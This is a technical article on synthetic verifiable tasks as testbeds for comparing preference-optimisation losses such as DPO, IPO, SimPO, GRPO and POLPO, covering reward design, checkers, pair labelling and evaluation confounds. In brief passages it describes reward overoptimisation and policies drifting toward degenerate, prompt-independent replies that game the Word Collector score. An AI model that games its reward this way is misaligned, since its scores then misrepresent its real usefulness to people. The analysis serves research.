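# Synthetic verifiable tasks as testbeds for preference-optimisation methods

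## Preference optimisation and the difficulty of comparing methods

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. This step usually comes after pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Developers use it because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one themselves. Since 2023 researchers have published dozens of methods for this step, and they claim that most of these beat earlier ones. One way to support such a claim is to test the methods on a synthetic verifiable task, such as long multiplication, where a program or simple rule generates the prompts and a short program can score the responses. The other common way is to have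 a second language model judge the responses.

### From comparisons to an objective

Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. The model being trained is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. The probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

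To get from comparisons to something a computer can maximise, one needs an assumption about how the comparisons arise. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

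If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response has a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1, and a 95% chance if it is higher by 3. Because the probability depends only on the difference in reward, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference, so the absolute level of the reward cannot be inferred from comparisons.

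Given some reward $r$, the standard goal is to earn as much of it as possible without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses that the policy generates. The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and $\beta > 0$ sets the penalty per nat. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which a learned reward is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

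The older way to do this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. First, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the comparisons by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

### The losses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, merged the two stages into one. Because the best policy for the KL-regularised objective has a closed form, they could express the reward through the policy's own probabilities and do without a reward model. Their method, DPO, is easiest to read with a shorthand for how far training has shifted the policy towards the winner relative to the loser:

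$$h_\theta = s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The term $s_\theta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. At the start of training the two policies are identical and $h_\theta = 0$. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big]$$

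with the same $\beta$ as in the objective. Training lowers this loss by widening $h_\theta$, and it takes its largest steps on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Only the gap counts. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of a course on RLHF, points out an odd consequence: the probability of the winning response can itself fall during training, so long as the loser's falls faster.

There is a second oddity, and it matters for anyone who labels pairs with a program. Suppose that one response beats another every single time. The Bradley-Terry model can fit a certainty only with an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as $h_\theta$ grows and its optimum gives the loser probability zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty has in effect gone. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, worked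 this out and proposed a squared loss, IPO, with a finite target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The constant $\tau > 0$ plays the same role as $\beta$, and many later papers write it as $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.1$, the IPO loss pulls the gap towards 5 nats and penalises any larger gap. In the IPO paper's two-response example, where the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, DPO ends with probability 1 on the winner for every value of $\beta$, whereas IPO with $\tau = 1$ ends at 62%. The paper's experiments used three or four possible responses and no language model, so they demonstrate the mechanism but not how large the effect is in practice. Stopping training early also limits the damage. Still, a program that marks correct answers as better than wrong ones produces this kind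 of deterministic preference.

SimPO drops the reference policy altogether. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, started from the observation that a model generates text from its own probabilities, with no reference policy in sight. After DPO training, they found, the winner had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their loss works on that average directly. With $a_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,|y|$ for the average, it is

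$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\gamma > 0$ is a margin by which the winner should lead. SimPO's $\beta$ is easy to misread because it only scales the reward and has nothing to do with a KL penalty, which is why Meng and colleagues suggest values between 2.0 and 2.5 for most of their setups but searched between 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO.

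KTO, PPO and GRPO also come up often. KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, rather than from pairs, and compares each response's implied reward with a running baseline. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, samples responses from the policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that score higher than a second trained network, the critic, predicted. A clipping rule limits the change in each update. GRPO keeps most of PPO but has no critic. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardises each reward by the group's mean and standard deviation. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) works out the resulting weights when the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. If a quarter of the group is correct, each correct response gets a weight of about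 +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so rare successes are weighted heavily.

### Offline methods and on-policy data

Offline methods train on a fixed dataset and generate no responses during training. Standard DPO, IPO and SimPO use fixed preference pairs, and KTO uses a fixed set of single responses. PPO and GRPO use on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current model during training. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, and note that in ordinary RLHF the new responses bring no new human judgements, because the reward model that scores them learned from the same fixed comparisons an offline method would use. When a program scores the responses instead, each new sample adds new, correct information. A comparison of PPO with DPO on such a task therefore partly measures the difference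 in how much information each method receives.

The line between offline and online methods is also blurrier than the names suggest, because "offline" describes how someone runs a method more than the formula itself. In their Instruct setup, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, then paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. Those data are on-policy at the first training step and slightly more out of date at each later one. A researcher could also sample new pairs halfway through training and continue with the DPO loss.

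### What a higher score can come from

Suppose a team trains one copy of a model with DPO and another with a new loss, and the new loss scores five points higher. If people supplied the preferences, nobody can look up $r^*$ to check which policy earns more of it. The gap may be due to the method, but it may also be due to the data, the tuning or the evaluator. Meng and colleagues report their experiments in enough detail to show all of these affecting the results.

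Differences in training data can affect results more than the choice of method. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own, SimPO reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.7% and DPO 40.3%, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. When the team used a stronger reward model to label the training pairs, DPO rose to 48.2%. This gain of 7.9 points was larger than the original 4.4-point gap between the methods, and it put DPO with the new labels ahead of SimPO with the old ones. SimPO also rose, to 53.7%, but the team had changed its $\beta$ and $\gamma$ in the same step, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the labels.

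Meng and colleagues found that the learning rate had a large effect on the scores and that its best value differed between methods. They searched it separately for each method and warned that earlier studies may have used poor settings for their baselines. Their own search was still slightly uneven, since the ranges they list allow twelve combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for SimPO but only three values of $\beta$ for DPO. This is hard to avoid when one method has more hyperparameters than another, as new methods very often do.

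The choice of evaluator causes the most difficulty. With the stronger labels, SimPO leads DPO by 5.5 points when the win rate is corrected for response length, an adjustment made because judges tend to favour long answers. Without the correction, the two methods tie at 47.5%, even though the responses and the judge are the same. Which figure is more accurate depends on what people would actually prefer, which nobody has observed. A different measure can even show a decline instead of an improvement. In the first version of the same experiment, both methods raised the win rate far above the starting model's 26.0%, but accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems with known answers, fell from 68.7% to 49.8% after DPO and to 50.7% after SimPO. Meng and colleagues suspect the training data, the settings or a mismatch in prompt format, but do not determine which.

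All this happened within one paper, where a single team held the base model and the code fixed. Comparisons between papers lack even that control. Li (2026) complains in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that each new algorithm arrives with its own base model, dataset and set of tests, and responded by putting 51 algorithms into a single codebase. Lambert argues that the algorithm matters much less than the base model and the data. If Lambert is right, the effect that a methods paper tries to measure is smaller than the effects of differences in base model and data.

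### Gold rewards, proxies, checkers and judges

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO and PPO on a task with a known reward function. The policy had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier chose the more positive of two continuations to create the preference pairs, and later scored the trained policies. The team could therefore measure each policy's true reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy over 22 training runs with different settings. DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL. This result could still reflect poor settings for PPO or something particular to film reviews, but not evaluator error, because the experiment defines a good continuation as one that the classifier scores highly. The team had no such function for summaries and dialogue, so they used GPT-4 as the evaluator. DPO's win rate on summaries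 was 47% or 54% depending on the wording of GPT-4's instructions, compared with 58% from human raters.

The classifier's score is a gold reward, the score that an experiment treats as the truth and uses to evaluate the trained policy. A proxy reward is a learned or imperfect score that training optimises instead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the two diverge. They treated one large reward model as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. As optimisation went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell, although the proxy reward kept rising. The same measurement with human raters as the truth would have required far too many labels.

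Both of these experiments stipulate their "gold" standard. The sentiment classifier and the large reward model are neural networks with quirks of their own, so a policy that scores well on them may still produce responses that readers dislike. A checker, which is a program that computes the reward of a response, is easier to defend as a standard. Mroueh distinguishes three kinds of checker, which compare an answer with a key, run tests on generated code, or verify a constraint such as a required format. Reinforcement learning that uses a checker's reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Li's main measure is a checker of the first kind, which requires an exact match with the known answer on 1,319 GSM8K problems.

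A language-model judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to pick the better of two. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers a model's response to a baseline's. Mroueh also describes a language model's assessment of answers as correctness checking when no answer key exists, but a model used this way is still a judge and is subject to the same errors, even if it returns only 0 or 1.

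A checker or a judge can serve as either the gold or the proxy in an experiment. In RLVR, researchers often use the same checker to train the policy and then to grade it, which leaves no gap between proxy and gold for the policy to exploit. The checker's score can still differ from what the researcher meant by a good answer.

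## Choosing a task and writing its reward

A synthetic verifiable task consists of a prompt template, a generator that fills it with a new problem, and a checker that scores the response. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sorting. The generator draws some numbers, the prompt asks for them in ascending order, and the checker compares the response with the output of an ordinary sorting program. Although sorting doesn't require a language model, the exact reward makes the task useful for comparing methods.

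There is a lot of freedom in how to write the checker, though, and small choices can change which training method comes out ahead.

### The four D2PO rewards

The four tasks written for *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) show the range of options. The paper tested whether a reward model that keeps learning during training could reduce the number of preference labels a method needs. Measuring this required tasks with a known true reward.

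In Word Collector, the policy replies to an ordinary chat prompt in 50 words and earns one point for each of 30 target words that appears in the reply. The targets are the top content words in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat prompts and responses. Unique Nouns gives one point for each different noun in a 50-token reply. The language-processing library spaCy identifies the nouns.

In Contrastive Distillation, the policy continues the first few words of a Wikipedia passage. The reward compares the probabilities that two existing language models give to the continuation, one with 1.3 billion parameters ($p_L$) and one with 125 million ($p_S$):

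$$r(x,y) = \log p_L(y \mid x) - \log p_S(y \mid x)$$

A continuation scores well if the larger model gives it a higher probability than the smaller one. The paper's formula doesn't divide by length, but several of its sample scores lie between 0.06 and 0.41, which looks more like an average per token than a sum over the whole continuation. Anyone who rebuilds the task has to settle first whether the score is a sum or an average, because a sum grows with length.

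In Math Expressions, the prompt is a random arithmetic expression with nested brackets. The response should copy it out repeatedly, each time solving one more sub-expression, the deepest and leftmost first, until a single number is left. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. The reward is minus the total edit distance between the response's steps and the correct ones, where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another.

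Singhal and colleagues print sample responses with their rewards, so one can check a score by hand. One prompt is `(((3 * 7) - 5) - (4 * (2 - 6)))`:

| Step | Correct | Sample response | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `((21 - 5) - (4 * (2 - 6)))` | the same | 0 |
| 2 | `((21 - 5) - (4 * -4))` | the same | 0 |
| 3 | `(16 - (4 * -4))` | `(18 - (4 * -4))` | 1 |
| 4 | `(16 - -16)` | `(18 - -16)` | 1 |
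| 5 | `32` | `34` | 1 |

The total is three edits, which matches the printed reward of −3.0. The model made only one arithmetic mistake, taking 21 − 5 to be 18, but it lost three points because it then carried the wrong number forward correctly. If its only mistake had been writing 34 at the last step, it would have lost one point. A response that solved 21 − 5 before 2 − 6 would reach the right answer, 32, and still lose points, because its second step would differ from the prescribed one. This reward therefore measures how exactly the policy follows a fixed procedure, and a method could raise it without getting more final answers right.

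Only Word Collector and Math Expressions use a checker in the strict sense, meaning an explicit rule that a person could apply by hand. Unique Nouns depends on a trained tagger that can mislabel words. For example, one response with a reward of 40 is little more than a string of capitalised words, including "Plogle". Contrastive Distillation does not define a correct response. The same text always gets the same score, but the score comes from two neural networks, much as Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment scores came from a classifier. All four can still serve as gold rewards. Only Math Expressions also generates its prompts; the others take theirs from existing text.

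Most of these experiments were small. A run with a 125-million-parameter policy took about two and a half hours on at most three GPUs, and the labels cost nothing. For a more realistic chat task, Singhal and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 500 comparisons, which cost $60 per run. A team with free labels can spend that money on repeating the experiment.

### Dense and sparse rewards

A reward is dense if it gives different scores to most responses, and sparse if nearly all of them score the same. Unique Nouns has a dense reward, since almost any two responses differ by a noun or two, and Singhal and colleagues found it the easiest of their tasks to optimise. A reward based only on the final answer to a hard problem is sparse.

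Sparse rewards cause trouble because preference methods learn from differences. Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. If it writes $n$ independent responses, the chance of getting at least one right and one wrong is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If each response is correct with probability $p = 1\%$, only 2% of pairs and 8% of groups of eight contain both a correct and an incorrect response. At $p = 50\%$, these figures rise to 50% and over 99%. When all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, DPO has no preference pair to train on and GRPO gives every response zero weight. A method that samples eight responses per prompt therefore has an advantage on a sparse task over one that samples two, regardless of how good its loss function is.

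Partial credit is the usual remedy when a model rarely receives any reward. In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built tasks by chaining simple ones, with each step's output used as the next step's input. In one version, the model reports every intermediate result, and its reward is the share of steps it completes before its first mistake. Another version hides the order of the steps and mixes in irrelevant ones. The reward is 1 if the model finds a sequence that produces the required output, and 0 otherwise. A 4-billion-parameter model received almost no reward on this version, and the team left it out of their experiments with that model.

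Partial credit also requires a judgement about which failures are better than others, and reasonable people disagree about this. The arithmetic response above would score −3 by edit distance, 2/5 by Xiang and colleagues' rule, and 0 from a checker of the final answer. Two other responses to the same prompt would be ranked differently depending on the rule. The first has a wrong number, 18, at step 3, but the later steps are right and it ends at 32. The second is correct until the last step, where it has 57. The first scores higher by edit distance (−1 against −2) and with a checker of the final answer, but the second scores higher by the number of steps before the first mistake (4/5 against 2/5). The choice of rule therefore determines which of the two responses DPO is trained to prefer.

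Dense scores also have a scale, which can distort the reward when scores are averaged across problem instances. *Reinforcement Learning Without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports training models on twelve programming-contest tasks that have no known perfect answer. Each program earns a score on several hidden problem instances. Averaging the raw scores lets an instance with scores in the thousands outweigh one with scores in the tens, even if the second separates good programs from bad ones more reliably. Lin and colleagues therefore ranked the programs within each instance. Models trained on raw scores improved at this kind of contest, but the gains did not carry over consistently to ordinary pass-or-fail coding tests.

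Changing a reward without changing how it ranks responses can affect one method and not another. Squaring every Word Collector score, for example, would leave the result of each comparison the same, so DPO would train on the same pairs. GRPO's weights would change because they depend on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Researchers comparing the two methods should therefore fix the reward's exact form before they see any results.

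### One correct response or many

A checker can compare strings when a prompt has only one correct response, but it needs a rule when there are several. A Sudoku puzzle can have more than one solution, so Zeng and colleagues' checker tests whether the response obeys the rules of the game rather than whether it matches a stored grid. In a version of Xiang and colleagues' chains where the model must put shuffled steps in order, the checker runs the steps in the proposed order and accepts any order that ends at the right value.

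Rules of this kind are often easy to write because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Zeng and colleagues' generator creates a Sudoku puzzle by blanking out cells in a completed grid, so no program has to solve it. For integration problems, the generator differentiates a function and gives the model the result to integrate.

Some tasks have many valid answers of unequal value. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, use classic planning problems such as finding a short route through a set of cities. Such problems need two programs, a pass-or-fail check that a plan breaks no constraint and a dense score for the plan's quality. Whoever writes the reward also has to decide how much worse an invalid plan is than a poor but valid one. Lin and colleagues gave invalid outputs the lowest reward and ranked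 only the valid ones.

The number of acceptable responses also limits what a task can reveal about a preference method. DPO's tendency to concentrate probability on responses that always win is harmless on Math Expressions, where only one response is worth giving. On a task with many good responses, a policy that repeats a single formula can earn the same average reward as one that gives varied responses, so variety is worth measuring too.

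Word Collector is especially open to this. Its reward does not depend on the prompt, so one fixed reply would score equally well for every prompt. The sample replies seem to be moving towards that. Requests for a legal memo, a web application and a recorded sales call all get variations on "I have provided" or "I understand your question". One reply earns 18 points with phrases such as "generate the best possible data to generate the first best data". This is acceptable for the experiment, which needed a measurable reward that a policy could raise, but a high score on Word Collector does not indicate whether anyone would want to read the reply.

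### Adjustable difficulty

A task separates methods best when the starting model succeeds some of the time. In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on groups of related tasks and tested it on tasks it had not trained on. Its score rose from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0.0% to 3.3% in games. Starting so close to the top or bottom of the scale left little room to tell a good method from a mediocre one.

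With a generator, the researcher can move a task into the useful range of difficulty by changing a number. Zeng and colleagues sensibly require that anyone able to solve the harder problems can also solve the easier ones. Sorting meets this requirement because a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. Xiang and colleagues set difficulty by the length of the chain, which has a steep effect. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently, it completes a two-step chain 81% of the time and a twelve-step chain only 28% of the time.

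Settings labelled "easy" and "hard" often differ in several ways. In Reasoning Gym's number-sorting task, the easy setting has 3 to 10 numbers with at most two decimal places. The hard setting has 50 to 100 numbers with two to four decimal places, drawn from a wider range. If one method holds up better than another on the hard setting, it may be better at long lists or at comparing decimals, and the score alone does not distinguish the two. Varying one parameter at a time is safer.

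Difficulty can also adapt during training. Zeng and colleagues start each task at its lowest level and add a harder level whenever the policy gets at least 90% of its attempts right at the current top level. The easiest levels drop out as the range moves up. This adaptive schedule keeps more of the prompts informative, and it beat training at fixed levels in their experiments. However, it creates a confound when comparing methods, because a method that learns faster will train on different prompts. Giving every method the same schedule is one way to avoid this. Whatever the training schedule, the final test should be the same for all methods. For their analysis, Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 whole tasks and drew 50 problems from each to make a fixed test set of 2,500 problems.

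### Generated prompts and fixed sets

Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators with matching checkers, covering areas including algebra, logic, graphs and puzzles. Some settings control a problem's difficulty or structure, and others change only its wording. For example, a logic puzzle traditionally about truthful knights and lying knaves can use sages and fools instead. Changing only the wording is an easy way to test whether a trained policy has learned the logic or the phrasing.

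Later collections are larger or make new tasks in other ways. Zeng and colleagues wrote 400 tasks by hand, many of them adapted from programming contests. *ReSyn* (2026) automates the writing of new tasks. Xiang and colleagues began with 300 simple tasks and combined them into tens of thousands of longer ones. *TRON* (2026) has 520 generators that produce images and questions about them. *Reasoning Core* (2026) mainly uses its generated problems for training on worked completions, although its scorers can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning. These collections are usually meant to improve models' general reasoning, which requires variety. Someone comparing two loss functions may learn more from three or four generators they understand thoroughly.

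A program can score answers to GSM8K and MATH, two widely used benchmarks from 2021, but the benchmarks are not synthetic. People wrote the problems, and the sets are fixed. MATH contains competition problems with worked solutions, which box the final answer so that a program can find it. It has 7,500 training problems, and a researcher who needs more, or slightly easier ones, has to look elsewhere. Building a new fixed set can be expensive. According to Zeng and colleagues, DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build.

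Because fixed sets are public and finite, their questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. Keeping a study's own training and test problems separate takes work too. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) removed 55 of MATH's training problems because they matched, or nearly matched, its test problems, but kept those that used the same template as a test problem with different numbers.

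Generated prompts reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. By default, the prime-factorisation task from Stojanovski and colleagues draws a whole number from 2 to 1,000, so it has only 999 different problems, and a long training run would cover all of them. Their statement that no two generated problems are identical therefore cannot hold at every setting. Before training, it is worth counting how many distinct prompts a generator can produce and reserving some for the test.

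A mistake in a template recurs in every prompt generated from it, whereas mistakes in individually written problems usually differ. Reasoning Gym's shortest-path example first tells the model to answer with a sequence of directions, then ends by asking for the length of the path. The stored answer is "up right right", although "3" would correctly answer the last sentence.

Human-written problems vary more than templated ones in phrasing and in the everyday knowledge they require, and they are closer to what users ask. A sensible approach is to use generated tasks to find out how two methods differ, then a fixed set of human-written problems to check whether the difference persists.

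### Tasks with an exact probability of success

Researchers usually estimate a policy's success rate by sampling. Singhal and colleagues, for example, measured the reward on 200 held-out prompts. With a sample that small, a policy that succeeds three times in 10,000 will usually look the same as one that never succeeds.

Sometimes one can compute the probability of a correct answer instead. If only one string counts as correct, as in Math Expressions, the policy's probability of producing it is the product of the probabilities it assigns to each token in turn. This doesn't work when the model can reason freely before it answers, because one would have to sum the probabilities of every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer.

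Yamashita and colleagues made exact calculation possible by shrinking the policy. Their task is based on FizzBuzz, a standard programming exercise. A correct program takes a number and returns "Fizz" if it is divisible by 3, "Buzz" if it is divisible by 5, "FizzBuzz" if it is divisible by both, and the number itself otherwise. The policy, which is not a language model, fills three slots in a ready-made program, choosing for each a divisor between 2 and some maximum $M$ and one of the three words. The program returns the word from the first slot whose divisor divides the number. Sixty checks test the program on the numbers 1 to 60.

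For target divisors $a$ and $b$, a correct program must test for "FizzBuzz" first and can then test for the other two words in either order. If $q_j(d, v)$ is the probability of choosing divisor $d$ and word $v$ for slot $j$, the chance of a fully correct program is

$$q_1(ab, \text{FizzBuzz})\,\big[\,q_2(a, \text{Fizz})\,q_3(b, \text{Buzz}) + q_2(b, \text{Buzz})\,q_3(a, \text{Fizz})\,\big]$$

The team calculated this after every training update. They could do the same for each of the 60 checks, so the evaluation had no sampling error, though chance still affected the training.

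The POLPO paper compares three ways of turning the 60 results into a training signal. An all-pass reward is 1 if the program passes every check and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of checks passed. POLPO, the paper's own method, compares programs in pairs instead of giving each a single number. It prefers one program to another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. If each passes a check that the other fails, POLPO leaves them unranked.

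With 3 and 11 as the divisors, 33 is the only number up to 60 whose correct output is "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained by GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98.07% of the checks on average, but its probability of passing the check on 33 was only 0.03%. The policy trained by POLPO had a 99.28% probability of passing that check.

Counting by hand shows how this can happen. A program that tests for 3, then for 11, and wastes its third slot on a repeat passes 59 of the 60 checks, or 98.3%, and fails only on 33. The policy had probably settled on programs like this. Another program tests for 33 first, then for 3, and also wastes its third slot. It gets 33 right but fails on 11, 22, 44 and 55, so it passes 56 checks. It needs only one more correct slot to pass them all, yet the pass rate ranks it below the first program, while POLPO leaves the two unranked.

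The all-pass reward avoids this problem, but it may never give any signal. With $M = 60$, a random program is fully correct about once in 2.8 million tries, and each training run was limited to 512,000. Until the first success, every program scores 0 and the policy does not change. With $M = 15$, the odds are about one in 37,000, so a run should find a correct program early.

Yamashita and colleagues also trained with POLPO's loss on rankings by all-pass and by pass rate, so the effect of the loss can be separated from that of the reward. The table shows how many of five runs reached a 90% chance of producing a fully correct program, with 3 and 5 as the divisors.

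| Programs ranked by | Loss | $M = 15$ | $M = 30$ | $M = 60$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pass | GRPO | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| All-pass | POLPO | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Pass rate | GRPO | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Pass rate | POLPO | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Checks passed, unranked if in conflict | POLPO | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The two losses show no difference with the all-pass reward. With the pass rate, GRPO looks better at $M = 15$ and POLPO looks better at $M = 60$. Five runs are few, and a gap of three against five could easily be chance. The experiment also used only one learning rate, and only POLPO's loss tied the policy to its starting point. Still, the conclusion about the losses clearly depends on the reward and the size of the search space, and a paper that reported only one reward and one search-space size would not show this.

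The effect is smaller with real language models. Yamashita and colleagues used GRPO to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. The model completely solved 41.5% of the problems when trained with the all-pass reward and 42.5% when trained with the pass rate, a gap about as large as the variation between runs.

The choice mattered more when the checks covered different things. In another experiment, the same model had to solve a mathematics problem while obeying up to three instructions, such as a length limit. With its reasoning mode off, switching from the all-pass reward to the pass rate raised the share of responses that obeyed every instruction from 55.7% to 76.0%, but lowered the share with a correct answer from 31.4% to 27.1%. The share that did both changed little, from 20.2% to 19.3%. With the reasoning mode on, the same switch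 raised the share that did both from 22.6% to 30.7%. The paper gives no spread between runs for these figures.

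## Turning checker scores into preference pairs and running the comparison

A checker scores single responses, whereas DPO, IPO and SimPO learn from pairs. To compare such methods on a checkable task, a researcher has to sample responses, score them, form and label pairs, train every method on the same budget and measure the resulting policies. Papers often cover most of this in a few lines of an appendix, but labelling deserves more attention because it alone can determine which method appears to win.

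### The best policy for a known reward

A researcher who knows the reward can work out in advance what a perfect method would produce. Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation for the standard objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a prompt $x$, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

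The sum $Z(x)$ runs over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this for the reward turns the objective, for any policy $\pi$, into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

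The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which gives each response its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Only C is correct, so it has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor for C is $e^{2} \approx 7.39$, and for A and B it is 1. Then $Z = 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05 \times 7.39 \approx 1.319$, and the best policy gives A 0.531, B 0.189 and C 0.280. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.283 nats.

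A perfect method on this task is thus right only 28% of the time, because going further would increase the KL penalty more than the reward. A is still the most probable answer, so an evaluation that always takes the most probable answer would give this policy a score of zero. The gold reward must be measured on responses sampled at temperature 1, that is, from the policy's own probabilities, because the objective is defined over that distribution. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that even perfect DPO training can leave the losing response more probable than the winning one if the reference policy favoured the loser strongly enough.

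### From samples to pairs

The usual method is to sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model, then pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) follows this method and cites earlier findings that five samples per prompt are enough for significant gains. Rafailov and colleagues instead used every possible pair, so four responses to a prompt gave six pairs.

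With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, most responses tie, and papers treat ties in different ways. *BEACON* (2025), which scores 16 responses per prompt with a reward model, drops a prompt if all 16 get the same score. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more permissive rule for judge scores. When several responses tie for the top or bottom score, one winner and up to two losers are picked from among them at random with a fixed seed. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge actions in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after each action. It sorts five responses per input into correct and incorrect pools, and drops the input if either pool is empty. The 880 inputs yielded 559 pairs, with at most two per input, so at least 321 inputs yielded none.

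Dropping ties changes which prompts the policy learns from, because very hard and very easy prompts seldom produce both a right and a wrong answer. A team that samples four responses per prompt will therefore train mostly on questions of medium difficulty, whatever mixture it started with. Reporting the share of prompts kept at each success rate shows this shift.

The Bradley-Terry model implies that a tied pair should be kept and labelled by coin flip. Over many labels, this trains the policy to leave the odds between two equally good responses unchanged. If a pair appears only once, its coin-flip label is just noise, and it is better to drop the pair.

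A checker that reads only the final answer will mark a response as the winner even if its reasoning is wrong, and *Q-Reflector* notes that correct verdicts do not guarantee correct explanations. Right and wrong responses can also differ systematically in length. The LLM-jp-4 team excluded any pair in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This filter is reasonable on a checkable task too, provided every method trains on the filtered pairs.

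### Deterministic and noisy labels

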